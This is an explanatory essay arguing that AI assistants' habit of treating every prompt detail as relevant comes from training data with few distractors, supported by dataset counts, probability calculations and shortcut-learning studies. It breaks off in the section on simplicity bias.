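# Training tasks as a source of AI assistants' assumption that every detail in a prompt matters

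## The argument and the training it concerns

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models (programs that produce text piece by piece) that companies have trained further to answer requests. Assistants often include a detail from the request in the reply, whether or not the reply needs it. Suppose someone types, "I'm a dental hygienist, I have two cats and I'm moving to Leeds in March. How long do I boil an egg if I want the yolk soft?" About six minutes is a good answer. An assistant might say that and then add that a small egg timer will be easy to pack for Leeds, which is true but irrelevant to the question.

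A *presumption of relevance* is the assumption that a fact bears on the task because someone supplied it. One explanation is that AI assistants learn this habit from their training exercises. The people who write these exercises seldom include facts that are irrelevant to the answer, so training rarely corrects a model for using every fact it is given.

### From base model to assistant

Developers begin with a *base model*, whose only task is to continue text. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, writes the training loss for a sequence of tokens s₁, s₂, … as −Σ log P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), which is small when the model gave each actual next token a high probability. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for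 researchers, explains that a base model treats an instruction as more text to complete rather than something to follow. It might continue the question about the egg with a second question about eggs, or with the rest of a forum post.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a pretrained model to answer prompts. Developers pair prompts with responses worth imitating and continue training with the same loss as in pretraining. When the prompts are instructions, this is usually called instruction tuning. Normally only the response tokens count towards the loss, so a detail in the prompt matters only through the response that follows it. Shi proposes counting the prompt tokens as well. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT, on roughly 13,000 responses written by human annotators, according to *From Tokens To Agents*, while newer systems are often trained on millions, many of them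 generated by other models.

Imitation supplies an acceptable response but doesn't measure how much worse another would have been. *Preference training* adds a comparison, in which annotators, or a model standing in for them, judge which of several responses to the same prompt is better. In the older method, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict these judgements as a score, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. It trains on triplets of a prompt, the winning response and the losing response, written (q, y⁺, y⁻) in *WildTrace* (2026), and raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser.

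For tasks whose answers a program can check, developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this as replacing the reward model with a fixed rule, such as whether the final number matches or the software tests pass. A reward that depends only on this final check is an *outcome reward*. In one widely used version, the model writes a group of responses to the same question, and training favours those that earned more than the rest. The prompts can be simple exercises, such as those *OLMo-Detect* draws from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

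Most companies do not publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the whole sequence for one family of models: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with a named dataset for each.

### The argument in five steps

Mathematics educators worried about the same habit in schoolchildren decades ago. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) recalls a question from 1980 that asked how old a ship's captain is if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. Most of the first- and second-graders who were asked calculated an answer from the two numbers anyway, for instance 26 + 10 = 36. The usual explanation is that standard word problems teach pupils to treat them as a game with its own rules. *Development of Children's Solutions of Non-Standard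 Arithmetic Word Problem Solving* (Jiménez and Verschaffel) lists four beliefs that children may pick up this way: every problem has a solution, only one number is correct, finding it always takes calculation, and all the numbers in the text must be used in the calculation.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) offers a similar guess that language models may turn an irrelevant remark into an arithmetic operation because similar remarks required one in the training data. The same argument can be applied to assistants in general.

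1. People write training prompts for a purpose.
2. Few of those prompts contain *distractors*, meaning facts, documents or tools that the correct response does not need.
3. Training therefore seldom penalises a model for using everything in the prompt.
4. The habit of using everything carries over to prompts of other kinds.
5. So assistants presume relevance more than they otherwise would.

Not all training prompts are written by people for a purpose. Developers also take prompts from records of real conversations and have models generate them in bulk. Establishing whether a dataset's prompts were written for a purpose requires evidence of who wrote them, under what instructions, and how they were then filtered. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) remark that most work on instruction tuning assumes a clean separation between an instruction and the material it applies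 to, whereas in deployed systems the material often arrives with logs, notes and leftovers from user interfaces. Even a prompt written for a purpose can contain unnecessary details, as when an examiner adds a spare number to catch careless pupils.

Counting the prompts that contain distractors requires a rule for what counts as one. A natural rule is that a fact is a distractor if removing it leaves the correct response unchanged. This works well for word problems but hardly works for a request to write a birthday message to a sister who is a nurse, since no single response is correct and the sister's job may or may not belong in it.

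The argument depends mostly on the inference that if distractors are rare in training, penalties for using every detail are rare too. If a word problem contains three numbers and all of them are needed, a model that always uses every number and a model that picks out the ones it needs can write the same solution, and no loss or reward computed on that solution will distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires a problem with an unneeded number, and even then the penalty depends on the target. If annotators wrote or preferred a response that mentions the unneeded fact, training pushes the model towards using it. An outcome reward gives no penalty for a superfluous remark as long as the final answer is right. The evidence therefore has to include responses and rewards as well as prompts.

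Developers can deliberately add the missing penalty. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), each prompt consists of labelled blocks, one of which specifies which instruction to carry out and on which data. The training set adds one to three decoy instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data but leaves the target output unchanged, so a model that follows a decoy incurs a higher loss.

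If training seldom penalises using every detail in a prompt, it leaves that habit in place where it already exists. Counting distractors can't show that training also creates the habit. For training to create it, using every detail would have to be easier to learn than selecting the relevant ones, or something in the responses would have to encourage it.

Experiments are needed to show whether the habit carries over to other kinds of prompt. Researchers mostly cannot see what existing models were trained on, and *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) gives this as the reason for fine-tuning models afresh, so that the experimenters control the amount of irrelevant context. Researchers could use the same design to test whether the habit carries over by training a model on one kind of prompt, such as arithmetic problems, and testing it on a very different kind, such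 as requests to summarise e-mail. The study tests models on problems that need longer chains of reasoning than those in training, which is a weaker check because the problems are still of the same kind.

The schoolchildren give some reason to doubt this. Strohmaier and colleagues note that pupils may know the question about the captain's age makes no sense, but answer with a number because they are expected to in a mathematics class. A model could likewise learn a habit that only exercise-like prompts trigger. The habit would then appear in tests built from word problems but rarely in ordinary use.

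The phrase "than they otherwise would" in the conclusion needs a baseline. One candidate is the same model before it became an assistant. The Olmo models are convenient for this comparison. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies the variety of models' answers using 13 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, versions saved after each later training stage, and six to which the developers applied reinforcement learning without first doing fine-tuning or preference training. Running the same test with unneeded facts on all 13 would show at which stage, if any, the presumption grows.

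Base models are an awkward baseline, though, because they usually need worked examples in the prompt before they answer questions in a usable form, and their own training now includes exercises. For example, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a base model from the Russian company Yandex whose training data includes tasks and solutions generated from scratch, and questions to answer from supplied documents.

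The better baseline is a second copy of the model that differs only in the share of training examples with distractors. Yandex's developers made a similar comparison. They asked the same factual questions with and without documents that lacked the answer, and compared the loss of accuracy before and after adding examples with irrelevant context to the training data. Such a comparison gives direct evidence about the cause if the rest of the training stays fixed.

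### Presumption of relevance, distractibility and context reliance

Experiments in this area measure several things under similar names, so a result about one can easily be mistaken for a result about another. *Distractibility* is the loss of accuracy, or change of behaviour, that results from adding distractors to a prompt. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) tests it by adding an irrelevant sentence to a school mathematics problem, which became the standard method. *Context reliance* is answering from the supplied text rather than from memory when the two conflict. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) tests it by asking a question after documents that support the correct answer, then after documents that support an incorrect one, and then without documents.

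Presumption of relevance and distractibility often occur together. In a problem from *GSM-Symbolic*, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190. Two models treated the fruit's size as relevant to the count, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

A model can also assume that a detail is relevant and still answer accurately. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a user's profile together with questions that anyone could ask. One profile described a widowed, diabetic, retired police officer, and the question was what GDP measures and how it differs from GNP. Claude Haiku 4.5 defined both correctly, then used the user's "background as a retired police officer" to compare GDP to a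 city's crime statistics. This is not context reliance, because nothing in the profile contradicts what the model had learned about GDP. The added comparison is, strictly, a change in behaviour, but a test scored only on the definitions would show no distractibility.

Such asides can still do harm, as in the *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's earlier interest in facial surgery. Detecting them requires checking the whole reply. *OP-Bench* (2026) does this with questions on topics outside a user's stored preferences, where any personal reference is unwarranted, and scores whether the reply contains one.

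A model can be distracted by extra text without presuming that the text is relevant. Suppose a model finds the date of the next meeting when the prompt contains only the page of minutes that gives it, but replies that the minutes give no date when the prompt contains forty pages. The extra pages made the model miss the date, but the reply included no irrelevant facts, and there was no conflict with memory. *From Tokens To Agents* mentions one possible cause: text in the middle of a long prompt tends to receive less attention than text at either end.

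A model can rely on context without assuming that every detail in it is relevant. Suppose a passage states that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model that would otherwise answer Canberra answers Sydney. The passage is false, but it addresses the question, so the model was right to treat it as relevant. The same model might still ignore a stray sentence about sheep farming. *LLM Microscope* (2025) similarly distinguishes incorrect context, which bears on the question but contains errors, from irrelevant context, which offers nothing useful and which a model should ignore. *CUB* (2025) also uses separate prompts to ask whether a context is relevant to a question and whether an answer faithfully reflects that context.

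Published descriptions don't always follow these distinctions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes a model relying too heavily on supplied documents, which sounds like context reliance, but its test measures distractibility because it compares accuracy with and without documents that don't contain the answer. The score alone doesn't show whether the model treated the documents as relevant or was merely confused by them.

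## How often training prompts contain facts that are not needed

According to the argument, people write training prompts for a purpose, and few of those prompts contain distractors. Anyone can check both claims where developers have published the prompts, and for school mathematics several researchers have counted the prompts that contain distractors. For most other kinds of data, the evidence is less direct and consists of what developers asked the writers for and where the rest of the prompt came from.

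### How people and models write prompts

OpenAI asked annotators to write three kinds of prompt for InstructGPT: any task that came to mind, an instruction followed by several worked examples, and a task suited to a use that a customer had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. In each case the writer starts from a task and adds what the task requires. Annotators wrote about 11,300 of the roughly 12,700 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, but the 31,000 or so prompts for reinforcement learning all came from customers, who wrote them for their own work. So even in this early system, the claim about purpose-written prompts fits supervised fine-tuning much better than reinforcement learning.

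Two public collections followed OpenAI's example in 2023. Databricks, a data-software company, had more than 5,000 employees write the 15,000 prompts and responses for its Dolly model from a list of categories such as brainstorming and classification. When a category needed a text, they copied one from Wikipedia. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, commissioned 10,000 prompts and responses from skilled annotators for No Robots. Under 5% of these prompts ask for facts from a supplied text. Most ask the model to write something, answer a general question or suggest ideas, and the annotator made up the whole prompt.

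No one seems to have published a count of unneeded facts in any of these collections. Counting them would be difficult because many of the prompts ask for poems or plans, which have no single correct response. But the writers had a task in mind and no instruction to add unneeded facts.

Developers also have models write prompts. In Self-Instruct, a widely copied recipe from 2022, a model reads a few of 175 tasks written by people, invents a new one, and then writes an input to fit it, much as a person would. In mathematics, according to *MathDebugger* (2025), one of the two main approaches is to have a model create questions from existing ones, for instance by rewriting them. If the originals contain no unnecessary numbers, the rewritten versions probably contain few.

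### What examiners tell question writers

Exam questions are another source of prompts. Their authors often work from written guidance, much of which discourages unnecessary facts. Boston University's *Best Practices in Multiple Choice Question Writing* (2025) tells authors to include only what is necessary to answer the question. The testing company ASC's *Item Writing Guide* (2025) asks for content with "no superfluous information".

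Guidance for medical exams is more divided, because a doctor has to pick out the important findings. NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the United States, tells question writers in its *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2022) to exclude irrelevant information "that may mislead the examinee". It also tells them to include information that makes the clinical picture realistic. An irrelevant detail that adds realism without misleading the examinee could satisfy both instructions.

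The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) helps produce the US medical licensing exam. Its *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) says that questions should not be "tricky" or overly complex, but it recommends patient cases partly because they make test-takers separate relevant from irrelevant information. The guide adjusts the amount of irrelevant information to the candidate. First-year students should get classic symptoms, while candidates for a specialist certificate can handle a wheezing patient who happens to be a farmer but has ordinary asthma rather than farmer's lung. An older NBME guide similarly suggests longer cases that mix key findings with incidental ones.

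An example question in the 2021 guide describes a 35-year-old woman with a hot, swollen knee. It gives her height and mentions that her 10-year-old son lives with her. The correct next step is to draw fluid from the knee, whether or not she has a son. Training on questions like this one would regularly expose a model to unneeded facts, but nobody appears to have counted how often.

Medical cases also show a weakness in the rule that a fact is a distractor if deleting it leaves the correct response unchanged. A case may contain five findings that all point to the same diagnosis. Deleting any one of them leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so each counts as a distractor under the rule, yet deleting all five would make the question unanswerable. This happens less often in arithmetic problems because they rarely give the same number twice.

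### Counts in mathematics collections

Unneeded facts are also easier to count in word problems, because many come with an equation for the answer. *Learning to Reason Deductively* (2022) compares each equation with the numbers in the text and reports the share of problems with at least one unused number. Song and Tavanapong (2024), in *How Much Do Prompting Methods Help LLMs on Quantitative Reasoning*, repeat its four percentages but define unneeded material more broadly, as anything mentioned in the problem that isn't required to compute the answer.

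*Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* (Wu, Shen and Jiang, 2024) reports the share of problems with an irrelevant condition, meaning a specification or piece of data unrelated to the solution. A condition in this paper contains at most one number, so a clause with no number could qualify. *A Meaning-based Statistical English Math Word Problem Solver* (Liang, Wong and colleagues, 2018) gives figures for two older problem sets, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) and one from the University of Illinois.

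| Collection | Share with something unneeded | What counts as unneeded | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAWPS | 6.5% | a number missing from the equation | *Learning to Reason Deductively* |
| Math23k | 8.2% | same | same |
| MathQA | 20.7% | same | same |
| SVAMP | 44.5% | same | same |
| GSM8K (1,319 problems) | 6.2% | a condition unrelated to the solution | Wu and colleagues |
| MATH (500 problems) | 3.8% | same | same |
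| AQuA (254 problems) | 14.2% | same | same |
| SVAMP (1,000 problems) | 36.7% | same | same |
| SingleEq (508 problems) | 0% | same | same |
| AI2 (395 problems) | 30.6% (121 problems) | irrelevant information | Liang and colleagues |
| Illinois (562 problems) | 0% | an irrelevant quantity | same |

The figures for GSM8K and MATH matter most because developers still train on both. They come from test problems, but the training problems were collected in the same way and should have similar rates. At a rate of 6.2%, GSM8K's roughly 7,000 training problems would include more than 400 with an unneeded condition. That is a small share, but a model trained on GSM8K is still sometimes trained on problems where using every condition gives the wrong answer. Experiments would be needed to determine whether 400 such problems are enough to teach a model to use only the relevant conditions.

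SVAMP is the outlier because Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, built it to test for solvers that rely on superficial patterns. Its 1,000 problems are altered versions of 100 existing ones, and one of the alterations was adding irrelevant information. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training material contains unneeded facts.

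SVAMP still shows how much the definition matters. Patel and colleagues labelled 281 of the 1,000 problems (28.1%) as having added irrelevant information, which is well below both percentages in the table. This is probably partly because a writer can make a number unnecessary by changing the question, without adding any information. In one original problem, a school has 542 girls and 387 boys, 290 more boys join, and the question is how many pupils there are. In the altered version, the question is how many boys there are, so the number of girls is no longer needed.

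The 6.5% figure for MAWPS would mean that about 154 of the 2,373 problems counted by Patel and colleagues contain an unused number. *Learning to Reason Deductively* reports its solver's accuracy on such problems in MAWPS, but warns that there were only three of them. The two counts are hard to reconcile, but the overall rate is plausible. MAWPS draws on earlier sets, including AI2, Illinois and SingleEq, and the 121 AI2 problems with an unused number would alone make up about 5% of the total. The 6.5% is therefore an average over sources whose rates range from zero to almost a third.

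### Unused numbers and unused facts

Counting unused numbers can overstate how often problems contain distracting facts. In *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*, Roy and Roth (2015) define an irrelevant quantity as one that is not used in creating the solution. In one of their examples, Gwen has 2 types of books, with 3 shelves of mystery books and 5 shelves of picture books, and each shelf holds 9 books. The total is (3 + 5) × 9 = 72. The 2 is unused, but it would mislead few readers because it only counts the two types that the problem then names.

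The same method misses every unneeded fact that isn't a number. In another example from Roy and Roth, Tom had $74 last week, washed cars over the weekend and now has $86, and the question is how much he earned. The calculation doesn't depend on how he earned the money, but comparing the problem's numbers with the equation doesn't reveal that the car washing is unneeded.

This is a difficulty for the argument, because nearly every word problem contains incidental details of this kind. The solutions use the numbers and mostly ignore those details, so a model trained to imitate them gets plenty of practice at leaving out facts, but seldom at leaving out numbers. The counts support the claim that mathematics training rarely corrects a model for using every *number*, but not the broader claim that it rarely corrects a model for using every *fact*. A habit of using every number would explain the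 answer of 185 kiwis in *GSM-Symbolic*, but it would not by itself explain why an assistant brings up a user's career in the police.

Solvers can often answer word problems without seeing the question, which is a second sign that writers select their facts for the task. This evidence doesn't depend on how a distractor is defined. Patel and colleagues trained three solvers on complete problems and then tested them on problems with the question removed. The best of them still produced the expected answer for 77.7% of MAWPS problems and 64.4% of those in ASDiv-A, a collection of problems for young children. If a text says that John delivered 3 letters to each of 8 houses, the obvious calculation is 3 times 8. On SVAMP, where the same facts often appear with different questions, the best score without the question was 30.8%. A solver can do well on the older problems from the facts alone only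 because the writer chose those facts with one question in mind.

*Learning to Reason Deductively* also gives weak evidence about the effect of such data. In Math23k, 8.2% of problems have an unused number, and the paper's solver was right on 87.1% of problems without one and 62.1% of problems with one. In MathQA, 20.7% of problems have an unused number, and the solver was right on 81.4% of problems without one and 67.4% of problems with one. The loss is smaller (14 points instead of 25) where more training problems had unused numbers, which is consistent with the argument. But Math23k consists of Chinese primary-school problems and MathQA of harder English exam questions, so the difference could have many other causes. The solver was also a small specialised network, not an assistant.

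### Collections for reinforcement learning

These counts all cover collections from before 2025. Developers have since assembled far larger ones for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) examines sixteen open mathematics collections of this kind, released from late 2024 to late 2025. Together they contain 1,673,514 problems, with about 1.2 million distinct texts among them. The paper checks for problems that also appear in standard tests but does not look for unneeded facts.

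Other audits check whether a problem is sound. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) keeps a mathematics problem only if a model judges that it is well posed and that its answer and worked solution are correct, and filters programming problems by running code. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) has a model judge each of 38,272 problems four times and removes 4,471, mostly for clear format or validity faults. A problem that includes an unneeded number can pass checks like these because it still has one correct answer.

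*Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) comes closer, because it breaks each problem into separate conditions and a goal. It then checks for contaminated instructions, faulty language, faulty conditions, conflicts between conditions and missing conditions. None of these five checks looks for a condition the solver doesn't need, so Gwen's problem could pass them all even if it also gave the price of her reading lamp.

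*MathDebugger* lists redundant content as a fault, in the same group as bad grammar and ambiguous references. A developer who removed every problem with such a fault would remove some of the examples that could teach a model to ignore unneeded details. However, "redundant" may mean repeated rather than irrelevant, and the list describes errors without measuring how common they are in a training dataset.

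No published audit of the 2025 and 2026 collections appears to report how many of their problems contain an unneeded fact. A rough guess is possible for mathematics. The sixteen collections in *What Should We Remove?* include the training portions of GSM8K and MATH, and much of the rest is competition mathematics, for which the nearest available figure is the 3.8% in MATH. Researchers could get a better estimate fairly easily by deleting one condition at a time, having a strong model solve what remains, and recording how often the answer stays the same.

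It is hard to estimate even roughly how many programming problems contain unneeded facts. Contest problems often set the task in a story about, say, a farmer and some cows, and a solver can ignore most of the story. The stated limits on the input rarely appear in the solution, but they often determine which method is fast enough. The estimate would range from very few problems to a large share of them, depending on whether the story counts as unneeded facts.

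### Passages, chat logs and repositories

Some prompts contain material that nobody chose for the question. In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension collection that developers have included in instruction tuning, crowdworkers wrote up to five questions about each Wikipedia paragraph. Each answer is a short span of the paragraph, and different questions use different spans, so much of the paragraph is unneeded for any one question. The texts that Databricks' employees copied from Wikipedia also contain unneeded material when the prompt asks for a single fact.

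In these exercises, the paragraph is always about the right subject. A model trained on them learns to select within a passage, but not that a whole passage may be irrelevant to the question. It can also learn that from datasets built around search. One version of HotpotQA gives ten paragraphs with each question. Two contain the facts needed for the answer, and the other eight came from an automatic search for similar text, so every example in that version counts as having distractors. When preparing their model's training data, Yandex's developers also deliberately added documents that didn't contain the answer.

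Real conversations are a further exception. People paste whole e-mails, essays and error logs into a chat and then ask about one line, and they mention irrelevant things about themselves. WildChat contains about a million conversations between the public and ChatGPT, and the Allen Institute has used prompts from it to train its own assistants. Nobody seems to have measured how common unneeded details are in the prompts that developers select for training, and filtering for "clean" requests could remove many of them.

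Software tasks contain the most unneeded material. In SWE-bench, a test that developers have since imitated to make training tasks, a model gets a report of a real bug in one of 12 Python projects and has to fix the code. On average, a project has about 3,000 files, and the programmers' own fix changes fewer than two of them. Even allowing for the files a model has to read to understand the bug, almost everything in the project is irrelevant to the task.

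A request is a *purposive request* if its author included each part for the sake of the task. The surroundings (the files, documents, messages and tools) are a *purposive environment* if someone composed them for the sake of the task. An arithmetic problem is a purposive request with no environment. In software tasks of this kind, the fault report is a mostly purposive request, but its environment is not purposive, because programmers wrote the 3,000 files over many years for other reasons.

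Tasks with an environment can still contain few unneeded facts. Suppose a developer has a model invent an office inbox with twelve messages so that an assistant can practise rescheduling a meeting. Each message exists for the exercise, and a lazy author will make all twelve about the meeting. The same goes for tool-use collections in which every example contains a call. Such tasks look like ordinary office work but may have as few distractors as a page of arithmetic problems.

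A model trained in real repositories gets practice at deciding which files to open, but not necessarily at ignoring parts of the request, since people who report a fault usually try to mention only what might help. Of the 3,000 files, the model sees only those it opens, so the unneeded text it has to ignore comes from search results and files that turned out to be the wrong ones. A model could become good at ignoring that text and still assume that every sentence in the user's message is there for a reason.

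The claim that few prompts contain distractors therefore holds best for numbers in school and competition mathematics, where the rate of distractors is mostly below 10%. It holds less well for exam questions aimed at adults, where the rate is 14% to 21% in AQuA and MathQA, and NBME's guidance suggests that it holds even less well for medical cases. It is plausible for short requests that annotators invent from scratch, but the rate there has not been counted. It is false for search-based question answering, for repairs in real repositories, and for the passages in reading comprehension tasks. How far it holds for a particular assistant depends on the shares of these kinds of example in its training set, which most companies do not publish.

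## How imitating answers could teach a model to use everything

Training examples that contain no mistakes could still teach a model to assume that every detail in a prompt matters. If nearly every fact in the training prompts is needed, a model that imitates the responses learns to expect this, and the expectation is correct for those prompts. The model makes mistakes only on later prompts, if they contain more unneeded facts than the training prompts did.

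### Why imitation matches base rates

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the sum of −log P over the response tokens. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that this is equivalent to minimising the divergence between the model's probabilities and the distribution of the training data. The model's probabilities therefore move towards the *base rates* of the training set, meaning how often each kind of response occurs in it.

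Suppose 100 training prompts look alike to the model, and 96 of the responses use a certain fact while 4 leave it out. If the model gives probability p to using the fact, its average loss on that choice is −0.96 log p − 0.04 log(1 − p). The loss is lowest at exactly p = 0.96, where it is 0.17. It is 0.69 at p = 0.5, and 0.28 at p = 0.999, because the model then gives very little probability to the four responses that leave the fact out.

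Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general argument. It concerns all the responses to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If their total probability differs from their share of the training data, the loss can be lowered by multiplying their probabilities by some factor close to 1 and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. Training can easily make this improvement, and once it has, the two figures agree. Kalai and colleagues apply this to pretraining, but supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss. Reinforcement learning does not, and they note that it can undo the match.

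A model that matches a base rate of 96% uses the fact every time if it always writes the most probable response. If it instead samples its responses at that rate, it leaves the fact out 4% of the time, but at random, and so mostly on prompts where the fact is needed.

### How strong a clue the wording has to give

Prompts rarely look exactly alike, and the wording often gives a clue about whether a fact is needed. Bayes' rule combines the clue with the base rate:

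odds that the fact is needed, given the wording = odds in the training set × (frequency of such wording among needed facts ÷ its frequency among unneeded facts)

*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) gives the same relation for classifiers. A classifier that has minimised this loss gives each class a probability proportional to how likely the input is given that class, multiplied by the class's share of the training set.

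Suppose 96% of the facts in a training set are needed, so the prior odds that a fact is needed are 24 to 1. *GSM-Symbolic* includes a remark that five kiwis were smaller than average. If such wording is ten times as common among unneeded facts as among needed ones, the odds fall to 2.4 to 1, and the fact is still 71% likely to be needed. Leaving it out would be the better bet only if the wording were more than 24 times as common among unneeded facts. If only 80% of the training facts were needed, the prior odds would be 4 to 1, and the same remark would be only 29% likely to be needed.

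The true odds for mathematics may be higher than 24 to 1, because the published counts are of problems, not the conditions in them. If 6% of problems contain one unneeded condition and the average problem has four conditions, only 1.5% of conditions are unneeded, and the odds that a condition is needed are about 66 to 1.

These odds are right for the training set but may be wrong elsewhere. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker describe this problem in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, using case-control studies, where researchers recruit people with and without a disease in proportions that don't match the population. A classifier trained on such data gives misleading probabilities for ordinary patients. Likewise, if only half the facts in real conversations are needed, the remark about small kiwis would have a 9% chance of mattering, but a model that carries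 over its training odds would still put the chance at 71%.

A classifier is easy to correct when the base rates are known. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* describes subtracting the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from that class's score. An assistant has no separate score for "this fact is needed" that developers could adjust this way, so changing the training data is a more obvious remedy.

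### A comparison of two policies

The Bayesian calculation treats each fact separately and takes the strength of the clue as given. Comparing two simple policies shows how the value of filtering depends on how well a model can filter. The numbers are again only illustrative.

Let q be the share of training problems that contain a distractor. The *use-all policy* puts every fact into the solution, so it is right on a share 1 − q of problems. The *filtering policy* leaves out facts that look unneeded. It drops a needed fact in a share e of problems, and it leaves out the distractor in a share c of the problems that have one. If dropping a needed fact and keeping a distractor are independent mistakes, the filtering policy is right on a share (1 − e)(1 − q(1 − c)) of problems.

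Suppose the filtering policy wrongly drops a needed fact on e = 5% of problems and catches c = 90% of distractors. When 4% of problems have a distractor, the use-all policy is right on 96.0% and the filtering policy on 94.6%. Filtering does worse because needed facts are so common that wrongly dropping even a small share of them loses more correct answers than catching distractors gains. When 20% of problems have a distractor, the use-all policy is right on 80% and the filtering policy on 93.1%.

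The two policies do equally well when

1 − q = (1 − e)(1 − q(1 − c)).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in q gives e = q(1 − (1 − e)(1 − c)), so the break-even share is

q = e / (1 − (1 − e)(1 − c)).

With the same e and c, this is about 5.5%, which happens to lie between the measured shares for MATH (3.8%) and GSM8K (6.2%).

The break-even share falls almost in proportion to e. With c still at 90%, it is 11% when e is 10%, 1.1% when e is 1%, and 0.11% when e is 0.1%. A model that hardly ever mistakes a needed fact for an unneeded one should therefore learn to filter even if distractors are rare. This prediction is a problem for the argument about training tasks, because today's assistants read far better than the models of a few years ago. If the two-policy comparison were a complete explanation, rare distractors would leave the habit only in models that filter badly. A collection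 with no distractors would still give even a very capable model no reason to filter.

Unlike a count of right answers or an outcome reward, the supervised loss gives extra weight to examples that the model confidently gets wrong, so it favours filtering out irrelevant facts more strongly. Suppose a model gives probability 0.999 to using each fact. A problem whose response uses the fact then adds about 0.001 to the loss, while one whose response leaves it out adds 6.9, nearly 7,000 times as much. Even rare distractors can therefore have a large effect on a confident model, provided that the training responses leave them out.

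### Learning from rare counterexamples

Older work on other shortcuts is relevant to the prediction. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the 393,000 training examples, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually does follow from it. Only 727 examples, under 0.2%, clearly broke this pattern, with a second sentence that added no new words but did not follow. On a test built to catch models that rely on shared words, a network with no pretraining scored 49.9%, about chance, and the best pretrained model scored 77.1%. When the researchers removed enough of the training examples that went against the pattern, most of the pretrained models also fell to about chance, but removing the same number of random examples did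 little harm.

Pretrained models can learn from very rare exceptions, but slowly. One model's accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on the difficult test kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stopped training when ordinary accuracy levelled off would have missed the later gains on the difficult test.

Rare exceptions also weren't enough when the distinction was harder. Tu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a task of judging whether two questions were paraphrases. Of the 364,000 pairs, 247 used the same words but differed in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" No model scored above 43% on the difficult test.

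In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested how the difficulty of a rule affects whether a network learns it or relies on a shortcut. They trained a small network to sort sequences of ten numbers by a true rule, and included the number 2 whenever the rule held, so that the 2 could serve as a shortcut. They then replaced some of the 200,000 training sequences with ones that contained a 2 but broke the rule. When the rule was that the sequence contains a 1, replacing 0.1% of the sequences was enough for the network to ignore the 2. When the rule was that the first and last numbers match, the network kept making mistakes even when a large share of the training set contradicted the shortcut. In experiments with English sentences, pretrained language models similarly needed fewer counterexamples to learn to use a feature that was easier to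 extract after pretraining.

In a word problem, the shortcut is to use a number because it is there, while the true rule is to use it only if the question requires it. That rule is probably much easier for today's models than it would have been for those of 2020, which supports the prediction. However, none of these experiments tested unneeded facts, and all used tasks with a few fixed answers.

### When the better policy is harder to learn

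The two-policy comparison assumes that training finds whichever policy is right more often. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that neural networks sometimes favour an easier feature over a more predictive one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves something similar for a two-layer network learning exclusive-or, a rule that depends on whether two inputs differ. When a simpler feature also predicts the answer most of the time, an amount of data that would otherwise be enough to learn the rule is no longer enough. A model could therefore keep using every fact even when the share of distractors is above break-even.

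Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to estimate how long this lasts. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training data, which has two parts: the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the bits needed to correct its predictions. For N examples the total is

bits to describe the model + N × average extra bits per example.

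A simple shortcut has a shorter description than a more complex rule but needs more correction. The complex rule becomes the better choice only when N is large enough for the reduction in correction to outweigh the longer description. To test this, the researchers trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5, with the digit's colour as an unreliable shortcut. Across this and related experiments, the amounts of data at which networks switched from one feature to another correlated closely with the predicted amounts (0.976).

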